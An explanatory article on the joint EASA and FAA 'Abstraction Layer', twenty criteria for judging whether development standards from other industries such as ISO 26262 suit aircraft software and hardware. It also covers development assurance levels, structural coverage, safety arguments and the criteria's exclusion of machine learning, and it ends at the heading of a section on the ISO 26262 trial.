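# EASA's Abstraction Layer and safety arguments for AI in aircraft

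## How aircraft software is approved, and what a safety argument is

The Abstraction Layer is a set of twenty criteria for judging whether a development standard from outside aviation, such as the car industry's ISO 26262, is good enough for aircraft software and electronic hardware. A task force that included industry members, led jointly by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began work on it in June 2019. According to EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force “Abstraction Layer” Report #3* (2024), the group drew the criteria from the key concepts of existing aviation standards. Under those standards, people write down what the software should do, then write code that does it. A learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, does not fit this process, and EASA has separate guidance for systems that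 contain one. Both the criteria and the guidance assume the usual approval process, which considers failures of the aircraft first and software only later.

### From a failure to a permitted probability

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after landing to reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, so that the brakes can grip. Suppose a computer raises them automatically and could raise them by mistake just after take-off. The manufacturer must first decide how bad that would be. For large aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on safety rule 25.1309, sorts failure conditions into five classes by their effect on the aircraft, the crew and other people, and gives a probability limit for each class. The last column of the table below adds the development assurance level that normally goes with each class.

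| Severity class | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight increase in crew workload | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
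| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

A sudden loss of lift a few metres above the runway would probably kill people, so the spoiler failure is catastrophic and its probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or lower. This probability is an average over the whole fleet. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the failure to occur in the life of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 60,000 hours each would accumulate 60 million hours, so at the one-in-a-billion limit they would expect 0.06 occurrences. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit comes from an overall target of less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident,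 each one is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

The FAA treats the number as a guideline that supplements engineering judgement, and the rule separately forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition. Designers must assume that any one element will fail on any one flight, however reliable it is. They must also count several failures as one unless they can show that the failures are independent, so two spoiler computers that share a power supply may be no better than one.

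### Development assurance and its three standards

Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a valve or a sensor from service records. A programming mistake has no such rate, because it is in every copy of the program from the first flight and causes harm whenever the right conditions arise. The FAA circular distinguishes an error, such as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, from a failure, which is an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. Testing cannot solve this problem. A single system would have to run for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours, and the circular describes exhaustive testing of complex systems as either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run.

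Regulators instead accept development assurance, a planned, checked and recorded development process that gives confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The development assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorous the process must be, from A, the most demanding, down to D. Level E has no objectives. The spoiler software is level A, so its developers must do the work that aviation reserves for the worst outcomes. The level does not imply that anyone has measured the software's error rate at one in a billion. The table's pairing of class and level applies to large aeroplanes. EASA and FAA note that the level for a given severity varies with the kind of aircraft, from drones to large transports.

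Three industry documents describe the work. ARP4754, from the standards body SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems, including validation (checking that the requirements are the right ones) and verification (checking that the design meets them). SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) revises the edition that the FAA recognises as an acceptable method in *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011). DO-178C covers software, and DO-254 covers electronic hardware such as custom chips. RTCA publishes these two in the United States, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes them as ED-12C and ED-80. For the spoilers, work under ARP4754 would produce the requirement the computer must meet and the level A assignment. DO-178C would then apply to the program, and DO-254 to any custom chip it runs on.

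None of the three is law. EASA's acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and the FAA's advisory circulars (AC) describe methods that each regulator will accept as showing that a binding rule is met. AMC 20-115D and AC 20-115D accept DO-178C, while AMC 20-152A and AC 20-152A accept DO-254. A manufacturer may propose another method. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a manufacturer that chooses DO-178C must satisfy every objective for the assigned level. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), a manufacturer that prefers an alternative must show that it ensures an equivalent level of software safety, and must obtain EASA's approval for the particular product or article.

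### Requirements, traces and coverage

Suppose the spoiler software must raise the spoilers when the pilot has armed them and either the main landing gear carries weight or the wheels turn faster than 70 knots. Developers refine a high-level requirement like this into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, then write the code. At each step they record which requirement leads to which piece of code and which test. A reviewer can follow these records down from the requirement to confirm that the developers implemented and tested all of it. A reviewer can also trace the code back up to its requirements to find code that no requirement calls for. For example, if a branch raises the spoilers when a maintenance switch is on and no requirement covers it, either somebody forgot to write the requirement or the branch should not be there.

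Some requirements legitimately have no parent. To filter out electrical noise, for example, the programmers may decide to ignore any gear signal shorter than 50 milliseconds. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, stresses that the software team has to pass such requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. They need to check this one because a filter that looks harmless could delay the spoilers.

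Structural coverage is a check on the tests. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Unexercised code points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody needs. At level C the tests must execute every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, under which every decision in the code must come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the subject of a NASA tutorial by Hayhurst, in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Here the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. The spoiler decision has three conditions and so eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

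| Test | Pilot has armed spoilers | Gear carries weight | Wheels above 70 knots | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | raise |
| 2 | no | yes | no | stay down |
| 3 | yes | no | no | stay down |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | raise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the arming, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight on the gear, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheel speed. Suppose the programmer typed "and" where the requirement has "or". One test with every condition true and another with every condition false would achieve full statement and decision coverage, but the faulty program would pass both and fail test 1.

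The requirement itself is also faulty, and no amount of coverage will reveal the fault. Just after take-off, the gear carries no weight but the wheels are still spinning at well above 70 knots. If the pilot armed the spoilers in case of an aborted take-off, the conditions of test 4 hold and the program raises the spoilers while the aircraft is airborne, as required.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

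A safety argument is explicit reasoning from evidence to a claim that a system is acceptably safe, and an assurance case is the document that contains both the argument and the evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence consists of the facts that the argument starts from, such as test results, analyses and proofs. The argument is the reason for thinking that the evidence supports the claim. Holloway and Graydon point out that people also use the word "argument" for the whole structure, and they call the individual step a warrant. They also include context, which fixes the meaning of terms and the conditions of use, and assumptions, which the case relies on without arguing for them.

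Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to draw such a case. It calls a claim a goal, a reasoning step a strategy and an item of evidence a solution, and joins them with arrows that mean "supported by". Written out as text, a small argument about the spoilers has four lines:

- Goal G1: The software never raises the ground spoilers in flight.
- Strategy S1, supporting G1: Argue that the software does only what its requirement permits.
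- Goal G2, supporting S1: The software raises the spoilers only under the conditions in the requirement.
- Solution Sn1, supporting G2: Results of tests 1 to 4 on the aircraft's own computer, with full MC/DC.

The strategy works only if the conditions in the requirement never hold in the air. A full diagram would show this assumption in an ellipse beside S1, where a reviewer could object to it. Such an objection is called a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The spinning wheels after take-off defeat the assumption, so the argument no longer supports G1, but G2 and the test results are unaffected. Evidence can also have defeaters. For example, the tests may have run on a laptop with a different compiler. A reviewer who accepts the results may still doubt the step from Sn1 to G2, because four short tests would not expose a memory fault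 that appears after ten hours of running.

### Implicit and explicit arguments

DO-178C does not require such a diagram. A developer satisfies its objectives, and the regulator checks the records and grants approval. When DO-178C appeared in 2011, its predecessor, DO-178B, had been the main route to approval for software on commercial aircraft for about two decades (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate '78*). Most of the reasoning that connects the objectives to safety is unwritten and known mainly to the people who drafted them.

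Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C by rewriting the standard as an assurance case in a slightly adapted form of GSN, following its wording as closely as they could. The main argument for level D has two premises: that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements given to the software team, and that the executable code satisfies those high-level requirements. A separate confidence argument covers planning, configuration management, quality assurance and the checking of the verification itself, including structural coverage. Levels A and B differ only in the confidence argument, so level A requires stronger grounds for believing that the software is correct but no demonstration of any additional safety property.

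The reconstruction exposed a gap in DO-178C's argument, which has premises about correctness but a conclusion about safety. Holloway and Graydon consider this step justified only because a separate system safety process supplies the requirements and reviews the derived ones. In the spoiler example, if that process misses the spinning wheels, developers who follow DO-178C will faithfully implement a dangerous requirement. Holloway and Graydon also ask whether the two processes can stay separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

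They also had difficulty finding out why particular objectives are there. Often neither the standard nor its supporting document gave a reason, and they wrote down a trivial warrant, that meeting these objectives is sufficient for this level. The committee behind DO-178C had tried to write a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed little on the reasons, and even less on why each objective belonged to a given level. The lack of an agreed rationale may do little harm for conventional software, since engineers have long experience of applying the objectives. But it matters a good deal when someone wants to replace one method with another, because nobody can judge whether a substitute for MC/DC is adequate without knowing what MC/DC is for.

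An explicit assurance case states those reasons for one particular system, so it can cover a technique that nobody considered when writing the standard. But someone has to judge whether the reasons are good, and specialists still disagree about how to do that. Holloway and Graydon mention disagreements over whether such arguments should be mainly deductive and whether their strength can be quantified. A list of objectives is easier to check consistently, but they found that even with such a list, the adequacy of the supporting arguments depends on the details of each project.

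Learned components make explicit safety arguments more attractive, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an emerging consensus in industry and academia for using such arguments. They will need to be adapted, however. Lee and colleagues, writing mainly about large generative models, argue that traditional safety cases depend on precise specifications and predictable behaviour, whereas developers discover much of what an AI system can do only after training it. A small network frozen before installation will normally return the same output for the same input, but it also lacks line-by-line requirements from which a reviewer could trace its behaviour.

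The Abstraction Layer is a tool that uses twenty criteria to assess development standards. EASA's guidance on AI, not the Abstraction Layer, divides an AI-based system into levels, down to the trained model, so that engineers can argue for each level separately.

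## The Abstraction Layer and its twenty criteria

EASA and the FAA set up the task force partly because avionics manufacturers wanted to use software and chips that suppliers had developed to other industries' standards. Collins Aerospace described the problem in slides that Duvivier introduced for EASA (*Webinar Task Force SW&AEH “Abstraction Layer”*, 2024). Components with a DO-178C or DO-254 history are hard to find, but many suppliers sell to carmakers and already follow ISO 26262. To use such a supplier's part, an avionics company traditionally has to reverse-engineer it by reconstructing requirements and tests for the finished product. Collins considers this expensive and would rather rely on the supplier's existing ISO 26262 evidence.

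The twenty criteria appear in EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023), which states that new technologies may need development methods that the aviation standards do not describe. Companies had also complained that those standards were inflexible, prescriptive and burdensome. EASA and FAA call the complaints anecdotal and give no figures for the burden. They also state that the existing standards meet current safety needs, so the aim was to widen the choice of methods rather than to fix an unsafe one.

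### The task force and its reports

Senior managers at both regulators signed the terms of reference in June 2019. According to the FAA's *Abstraction Layer Information* (2024), three trade associations nominated the industry members: the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) and ASD, which represents European aerospace and defence companies. The people who would have to satisfy the regulators therefore helped write the criteria, which the published text presents as a consensus.

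During its first phase, the group also looked for standards worth assessing. In order of priority, Duvivier lists ISO 26262 for cars, ASTM F3201-16 for software in drones, and EN 50128 for railway control and protection systems. On 30 June 2021, the group delivered a report with all twenty criteria. It recommended trying the criteria on ISO 26262, having the regulators publish them with an explanation of how they fit the existing rules, and working out how regulators could recognise a standard after an assessment. According to EASA and FAA, their joint management board agreed the same month, and ASD and GAMA endorsed the criteria in December 2021.

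The second phase ran until December 2023. Brazil's regulator and Embraer joined, as did Canada's regulator and Bombardier. The trial on ISO 26262 led the group to clarify a few parts of the text and gave it the experience to write a user guide. The public version of the criteria is dated October 2023, and the two regulators announced it that December. In EASA's announcement, certification director Rachel Daeschler said the criteria gave "far greater scope" for accepting standards from industries such as car manufacturing without requiring a full demonstration of compliance with aviation's own standards.

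A companion report on how the criteria fit into the regulatory system followed in 2024, and EASA offers both documents on one page. The regulators did not publish the report on the ISO 26262 trial. Duvivier explains that its only purpose was to validate the Abstraction Layer, but without it, nobody outside the group can check how well the criteria worked.

### From activities to reasons

The task force worked from the bottom up, starting with DO-178C, DO-254 and the regulators' documents that accept them, because these standards have a history of successful use. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (ML Certification Workgroup, 2021) contrasts this approach with the FAA's Overarching Properties, an attempt to find a minimum set of properties that would justify approving any product.

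For each process in the existing standards, the group asked what developers do, what that activity achieves and why anyone needs the result. The group used the second answer as the text of a criterion and the third as its rationale. It then added evaluation items, which are the points to check under a criterion.

Measuring structural coverage, for example, shows whether tests derived from requirements have reached every part of the program. This matters because an untested part might do something unexpected. The resulting criterion, DETECT UNINTENDED FUNCTION, mentions structural analysis only as an example, so a standard that uses another well-defined method could still satisfy it.

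According to EASA and FAA, the criteria were difficult to word. If they stayed too close to DO-178C, only a copy of DO-178C could meet them, but if they were too general, an assessor could miss a weakness that matters for safety. The wording also had to suit both software and hardware. The group first extracted the concepts for each separately, then merged them where it could and marked the remaining differences.

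The group did not specifically analyse the DO-178C supplements for object-oriented programming and formal methods (techniques that use mathematical proof). It also left out certification liaison, the part of the aviation standards that governs a developer's dealings with the regulator, because it did not expect a standard from another industry to contain an equivalent. Developers would still have to do this liaison whatever standard they used.

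The written rationales partly fill a gap in DO-178C, whose committee never agreed on a full set of reasons for its objectives. Many are informative, such as the rationale that developers should coordinate added functions with the system and safety teams to reduce the risk of an unacceptable effect on safety. Others add little. For example, the criterion FEEDBACK requires a process that ensures "coherency between processes", and the first reason given for it is to ensure coherency between processes. Holloway and Graydon had the same difficulty when they reconstructed DO-178C's argument and had to write trivial warrants.

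### The twenty criteria

Most of the criteria begin with "A defined process ensures" because an assessor applies them to a standard rather than a product. The assessor checks whether the standard requires developers to carry out a process with the stated result. The table lists the criteria by their names and numbers in the report, with a plain description of each result.

| Process | Criterion | Result that the process must ensure |
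|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1. PLAN DEFINITION | Developers have plans detailed enough for any team member to carry out the work in the same way. |
| Planning | 2. PLAN AGREEMENT | Everyone who must follow the plans has seen them and agreed to them. |
| Specify | 3. SPECIFY REQUIREMENTS | Developers have recorded, completely and correctly, what the item should do in its operating environment. |
| Specify | 4. COORDINATE EMERGING FUNCTIONALITY | The system and safety teams have agreed to any function that developers add beyond the system requirements. |
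| Specify | 5. SPECIFY DESIGN | Developers have an architecture that fits the requirements and safety concerns and is detailed enough to build from. |
| Realize | 6. REQUIREMENTS REALIZATION | The finished item implements all its requirements and its architecture correctly. |
| Realize | 7. TRANSFORMATION CONTROL | Developers work in steps small enough to reveal mistakes and unplanned additions. |
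| Realize | 8. DOCUMENT FOR USE | Hardware only: users of a device know its functions and the limits on its use. |
| Verify | 9. VERIFY REQUIREMENTS | Testers have checked the item against all its requirements in its operating environment. |
| Verify | 10. DETECT UNINTENDED FUNCTION | Those checks have reached every element of the item. |
| Transfer | 11. TRANSFER | Production staff have what they need to manufacture the item or load it correctly. |
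| Specific topics | 12. TOOLS | Developers have grounds for trusting each tool that could introduce an error or fail to detect one. |
| Specific topics | 13. DA FOR HW COTS IP | Chip designers have assessed any bought-in design block and made up for what they cannot see of its development. |
| Specific topics | 14. CONFIGURATION DATA ITEM | Settings that developers produce separately from a program stay within the limits defined for it. |
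| Specific topics | 15. USER MODIFIABLE SOFTWARE | Changes that a user makes after approval cannot harm the rest of the software. |
| Transverse | 16. FEEDBACK | People who find a wrong or missing input report it to whoever can correct it. |
| Transverse | 17. CONFIGURATION MANAGEMENT | Developers can identify, retrieve and reproduce the approved version. |
| Transverse | 18. CHANGE MANAGEMENT | Developers control and trace every change. |
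| Transverse | 19. PROBLEM REPORTING | Developers record each deficiency and then correct it, mitigate it or justify leaving it. |
| Transverse | 20. PROCESS ASSURANCE | Independent staff have confirmed that developers kept to their plans or obtained acceptance for departures. |

"Realize" here means turning requirements and an architecture into a finished item, either an executable program (software) or a manufactured or programmed chip (hardware). Transverse processes support all the others. A standard doesn't have to divide its work this way, because an assessor can judge each criterion on its own.

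The specific topics apply only when a developer uses the technique they cover. For example, if the developers of the spoiler computer kept the 70-knot wheel-speed threshold in a separate settings file, CONFIGURATION DATA ITEM would apply. The requirements would have to define the acceptable values, and testers would have to check both the file and the program's behaviour with it. TOOLS applies if a compiler turns the source code into the executable program. Developers must then either qualify the compiler, by producing evidence that they can trust it, or have an independent way of catching any error it introduces. The criterion requires only credit equivalent to aviation's own and gives no method for judging another industry's rules for qualifying tools.

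COORDINATE EMERGING FUNCTIONALITY covers the derived requirements of DO-178C, such as the programmers' decision to ignore gear signals shorter than 50 milliseconds. The people responsible for the whole system and those who assess its safety must agree to that filter. If the design affects cybersecurity or the development of a connected device, the developers must also consult the teams responsible for those areas.

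### DETECT UNINTENDED FUNCTION in detail

Each criterion consists of its text, a rationale and a set of evaluation items. The table below shows the tenth criterion in full, with slightly simplified wording.

| Part | Content | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A defined process ensures that verification based on requirements has covered each element of the item, so as to rule out unexpected or undefined behaviour. | None |
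| Rationale | To have an objective measure of whether verification of the item is complete, separate from whether verification of the requirements is complete; and to rule out unexpected behaviour. | None |
| Evaluation item 1 | The process uses a well-defined method, such as structural analysis for software or elemental analysis for hardware. | `[A/B][C(SW)]` |
| 1a | For hardware, developers define which part of the item the analysis covers, and divide it into elements small enough to reveal an unintended function. | As item 1 |
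| 1b | Developers define how they will measure coverage, in a way that suits the type of element. | As item 1 |
| 1c | Developers analyse the results and either justify each gap or report it to the process that can deal with it. | As item 1 |
| Evaluation item 2 | The process has a means of ensuring that no intermediate representation of the item leads to an unintended function that affects safety functions. | `[A/B][C(SW)]` |

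The rationale distinguishes testing every requirement from testing every part of the program. Tests can pass for every requirement and still leave part of the program untested because nobody wrote a requirement for that part. For example, the spoiler program might contain a branch that raises the spoilers when a maintenance switch is on. The four tests of arming, weight and wheel speed cover the stated requirement completely but never operate that switch.

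Evaluation item 1c determines what happens next. If engineers need the branch on the ground, they can keep it, provided they justify it and identify what deactivates it in service. If nobody needs it, the work returns to the realize process, where the programmers remove the branch. If a requirement covers the branch but the testers overlooked it, they write the missing test. The report lists these as the main outcomes and does not exclude others, so a missing requirement could go back to the specify process.

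Evaluation item 2 concerns the forms an item takes during development, such as a model, source code or a written description of a circuit. For example, a compiler may add machine instructions that match nothing in the source code, and measuring coverage of the source code alone would miss them. The developers need to show that such additions do not introduce a function that interferes with safety.

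The mark `[A/B][C(SW)]` means that an evaluation item applies to both software and hardware at levels A and B, but only to software at level C. The difference comes from the existing standards. DO-178C requires structural coverage for software from level C upwards. DO-254 calls for this kind of additional verification of hardware only at levels A and B, as Tech Design Forum's *Using assertions in ‘elemental analysis’ for airborne hardware development* explains. Engineers typically do it by measuring code coverage while they simulate the chip's design. It is needed because a chip, like software, can implement all its requirements accurately and also contain other functions, some of them destructive.

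DETECT UNINTENDED FUNCTION does not specify how thorough the coverage must be, beyond the phrase "appropriate to the type of elements". DO-178C, by contrast, has a stricter measure for each higher level, up to MC/DC at level A. If another standard required only statement coverage for its most critical software, an assessor would have to decide whether that was enough for level A.

### What changes from level A to level D

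The letters correspond to the development assurance levels. EASA and FAA assigned them to individual evaluation items, so a criterion can demand less at a lower level without disappearing. These are the main patterns:

| Mark | Where the evaluation item applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `[A/B/C/D]` | All levels | Developers record which system requirement each item requirement comes from. |
| `[A/B/C][D(SW)]` | All levels, except hardware at level D | Independent staff check that developers followed the plans. |
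| `[A/B/C][D(AEH)]` | All levels, except software at level D | Plans describe how the processes depend on one another. |
| `[A/B/C]` | Levels A to C | Developers refine software requirements until they can write code directly from them. |
| `[A/B]` | Levels A and B | People or tools independent of the realize process verify the item. |

AEH stands for airborne electronic hardware. For software at level D, the criteria TRANSFORMATION CONTROL and DETECT UNINTENDED FUNCTION have no applicable evaluation items. This fits the level D argument that Holloway and Graydon found in DO-178C, because that argument does not depend on the steps between the high-level requirements and the executable program.

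The same evaluation items apply to level A software, whose failure could destroy an aircraft, and level B software, whose failure could cause a few serious injuries. The two levels can still differ in practice, because PLAN DEFINITION calls for plans that demonstrate enough rigour for the required confidence, and for a degree of independence that suits the level.

EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* applies to hardware at levels A to C, with only a limited set of objectives at C. Developers of level D hardware do not have to use it, but most of the twenty criteria still include evaluation items for hardware at that level. As the criteria are written, a standard from the car industry would have to meet all of those items before an assessor could call the criteria satisfied at level D.

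### Types of error and types of evidence

The task force decided which levels an evaluation item should apply to by considering what kind of mistake the item helps to prevent or find. It distinguished five kinds, which the table illustrates with possible mistakes in the spoiler computer.

| Type of error | Meaning | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Developers turn one description into another incorrectly. | The requirement contains "or", and the programmer types "and". |
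| Emerging or unintended | An added or unwanted function interferes with the intended one. | A noise filter delays the spoilers after landing. |
| Global | Parts of one description do not fit together. | One requirement gives wheel speed in knots, and another gives it in kilometres per hour. |
| Local | A single element is defective. | A requirement to raise the spoilers "promptly" gives no time limit, so nobody can test it. |
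| Interface | Developers misunderstand or omit a feature of a connection. | The sensor sends 1 for "no weight on the gear", and the program treats 1 as "weight on the gear". |

Where an evaluation item guards against every type, as most of those on planning do, the task force labelled it "all errors".

The most dangerous mistake in the spoiler example, a requirement that overlooks the spinning wheels after take-off, does not fit easily into this scheme. If the mistake is in the system requirement, the software developers can transform that requirement correctly, with consistent and testable wording, and still produce a dangerous program. Under FEEDBACK, they should report an incorrect input if they notice one, but the system safety process remains mainly responsible for finding such mistakes, as it is under DO-178C.

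The task force also distinguished two ways in which evaluation items help. A "directly-impacting" means provides direct evidence that an item behaves safely and as intended, while a "confidence-adding" means gives people more reason to trust that evidence. For example, correctly transforming system requirements into software requirements is directly-impacting. Recording which requirement came from which is confidence-adding, because the program might behave the same way without the record, but a reviewer would find it harder to confirm that the developers had implemented everything.

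The boundary is open to dispute. EASA and FAA class all of DETECT UNINTENDED FUNCTION as directly-impacting, but Holloway and Graydon placed structural coverage in DO-178C's confidence argument, as a check on the tests. Both readings are defensible. Measuring coverage does not change the program or show that it meets a requirement, so it looks like a check on other evidence. But it can reveal a branch that would raise the spoilers in flight, and removing that branch makes the aircraft safer. The two sources also disagree on configuration management, which the task force calls directly-impacting and Holloway and Graydon count towards confidence.

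EASA and FAA suggest that the classification might be used to judge the risk of a missing process in another standard. A missing source of direct evidence would presumably matter more than a missing cross-check, but the agencies do not draw such conclusions themselves.

### Independence

People tend to overlook their own mistakes. A programmer who wrongly believes that the sensor sends 1 for "weight on the gear" will probably write a test that assumes the same thing, and the faulty program will pass. The report therefore defines independence as a separation of responsibilities in which a person or tool other than the producer evaluates the work.

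The independence rules cover evaluation, verification and process assurance. Many criteria end with an evaluation item, beginning with the word "Check", that requires a process for confirming that the developers have met the earlier items. At levels A and B, whoever performs the check must be independent of whoever did the work. Verification of the finished item must be independent of the realize process. Process assurance, which confirms that developers followed their plans, must be independent of every other process.

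The general rule on verification specifies no level, but the corresponding evaluation item in VERIFY REQUIREMENTS applies only at levels A and B. An assessor would probably follow the mark on the evaluation item, since the marks exist to set the levels.

DO-178C specifies whether independence is required for each objective. The task force instead adopted the broader approach of DO-254, and acknowledges the departure. The broader rule is easier to apply to a standard with a different structure, but it means that the Abstraction Layer does not exactly reproduce DO-178C's treatment of independence, which both consider important.

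### Neither a standard nor a means of compliance

A developer cannot get spoiler software approved by showing that it meets the twenty criteria. A development standard describes activities in enough detail for people to carry them out, but the Abstraction Layer describes only the results those activities should have. Duvivier defends detailed standards on practical grounds, saying that without them regulators and companies would argue endlessly over subjective judgements and applicants might be treated differently from one another.

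For similar reasons, EASA and FAA place the Abstraction Layer outside the regulatory framework. They do not intend to accept it as a means of compliance or to use it on individual products, where each assessment might reach a different result. It is meant to help industry and regulators assess a public standard, which the regulators might later recognise through a separate procedure. EASA and FAA also intend to keep the copyright and control over future changes.

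The criteria are also limited to methods for developing one item, or a group of closely connected items such as those on a processing platform. They do not cover the whole aircraft or the incremental approval of shared computing platforms that host many functions.

The criteria also depend on someone being able to write down what the item should do. EASA and FAA write that the Abstraction Layer "is based on the existence of requirements". SPECIFY REQUIREMENTS calls for those requirements, REQUIREMENTS REALIZATION for an item that implements them, and VERIFY REQUIREMENTS for tests against them. DETECT UNINTENDED FUNCTION relies on the same tests to find what the requirements left out. This dependence comes from the bottom-up method, which drew the criteria from DO-178C and DO-254, standards that are also based on requirements. A method that judged software only by its record in service, with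 no stated requirements, would fail several criteria.

### The exclusion of AI and a mistaken reading

The Abstraction Layer "does not cover Artificial Intelligence and Machine learning", according to a note in the report's purpose section. EASA and FAA exclude AI because its challenges go far beyond development assurance and require new concepts of "learning assurance" that still need investigation.

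A reader could easily miss this note. Elsewhere the report describes the criteria as a help in introducing novel technologies, but only "where a development assurance approach is viable". EASA's December 2023 announcement repeats the hope about novel technologies without that condition and does not mention AI. Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably assume that these technologies include machine learning.

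A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE is writing a dedicated standard, ED-324 or ARP6983, for aeronautical systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, the two organizations aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). Workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, give the end of 2026 as the expected publication date.

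Some writers have nevertheless presented the Abstraction Layer as a scheme for AI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (Sherifi, 2024) considers how developers might gain approval for controllers that learn by trial and error. After introducing the Overarching Properties, Sherifi states that EASA has taken a similar approach with a framework called the "Abstraction Layers", and that both rest on "methods of good argumentation to certify AI based systems".

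The task force's text contradicts this account. It explicitly excludes AI, and it had been public for about a year when Sherifi's paper appeared. The plural is also wrong, because there is only one Abstraction Layer. The FAA and EASA led the work jointly. The criteria list results that a development process should achieve, and an assessor records whether a standard provides for each one. They do not provide a method of argumentation. Sherifi cites no source for the statement, and the paper's reference list does not include the task force's report.

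Sherifi's description fits the Overarching Properties much better. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA report, uses these properties to build arguments about a machine-learning system that helps line an aircraft up with a runway. The mistake has little effect on Sherifi's own proposal, which combines the Overarching Properties with existing standards and a switch to a conventional backup controller, none of which depends on the Abstraction Layer.

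The confusion may have started with the 2021 *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, which described the Overarching Properties and the Abstraction Layer side by side under the heading "Towards new practices". Sherifi lists eight "High-Level Properties" for AI and attributes them to EASA, but the list matches the white paper's almost word for word, so the pairing of the two frameworks may also have come from there. The white paper predicted that the Abstraction Layer would probably not be a complete means of compliance for machine learning, and that anyone who used it for that purpose might have to add ways of assessing the new development methods. The regulators left machine learning out when they published the criteria in 2023.

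## How a standard from another industry is assessed and accepted

Before a regulator accepts a standard from another industry for conventional software or hardware, aviation companies and regulators compare its text with the twenty criteria. If the result looks promising, they try the standard on real components and work out what developers must add to it. There is no public sign that EASA or the FAA had accepted any standard this way by late 2026.

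### Comparing a standard with the criteria

EASA and FAA divide the assessment into four steps:

| Step | Who takes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name a public standard | Aviation industry | A candidate |
| Form a working group | Industry and regulators | Terms of reference and a list of participants |
| Compare the standard with the criteria | Industry and regulators | A mark for each evaluation item and a list of gaps |
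| Decide whether to proceed | Industry and regulators | A decision |

A company that sees a use for ISO 26262 first proposes it to a trade association such as GAMA or ASD, which finds out whether other companies want it too. This keeps the industry from spreading its effort over many standards at once. According to the user guide that EASA and FAA published with the criteria, the regulators do not expect to support requests from other industries or from suppliers who simply hope to sell to aviation. A carmaker's chip supplier would need an avionics company to make the request.

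Industry leads the working group. The group's technical members should have long experience with DO-178C or DO-254, and it should invite participants from every region where companies expect to use the candidate standard. Experts in that standard take part only as advisers. EASA and the FAA consider their advice essential because these experts know how people apply the standard and what evidence a supplier normally keeps. However, the agencies worry that the experts may be biased towards accepting it.

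The assessment group can limit its work, for example to software or to particular development assurance levels. Members read the standard and note which sections seem relevant. Individuals or teams of two to four then analyse the criteria assigned to them, and the whole group reviews their work and tries to agree on every mark.

The group marks an evaluation item MET if the standard fully provides what the item calls for, PARTIAL if it provides some of it, and NOT MET if it does not address the item. For MET, the group only has to cite the relevant section. For the other marks, it has to explain what is missing. The table shows how the group might apply DETECT UNINTENDED FUNCTION to an invented software standard.

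| Evaluation item | What the invented standard requires | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Divide hardware into elements for analysis | Not applicable to software | None |
| 1b. Define how to measure coverage | Testers measure which statements and decisions their tests exercise. | MET |
| 1c. Analyse the results and justify or report each gap | Testers list unexercised code, but nobody has to justify or remove it. | PARTIAL |
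| 2. Keep unintended functions out of intermediate forms | There is no requirement about instructions that a compiler adds. | NOT MET |

According to the webinar slides that Duvivier introduced in May 2024, a standard fully satisfies a criterion only if it meets every applicable evaluation item. The invented standard therefore does not fully satisfy this criterion for software at levels A to C. None of these items applies to software at level D, so the group could report no gap under this criterion and recommend the standard for level D only. The slides suggest limits of this kind, and according to them, it is likely that no outside standard will meet the criteria completely.

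A PARTIAL mark could mean that a standard omits one record or most of an evaluation item. The user guide has no scoring system or passing threshold, so the notes matter more than a count of the marks. The group may propose extra work to close the gaps, but it can submit its assessment without doing so. Regulators and companies then consider whether enough companies still want the standard and whether closing the gaps is practical. If they proceed, they decide which levels and which kinds of software or hardware to consider.

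### The trial on ISO 26262

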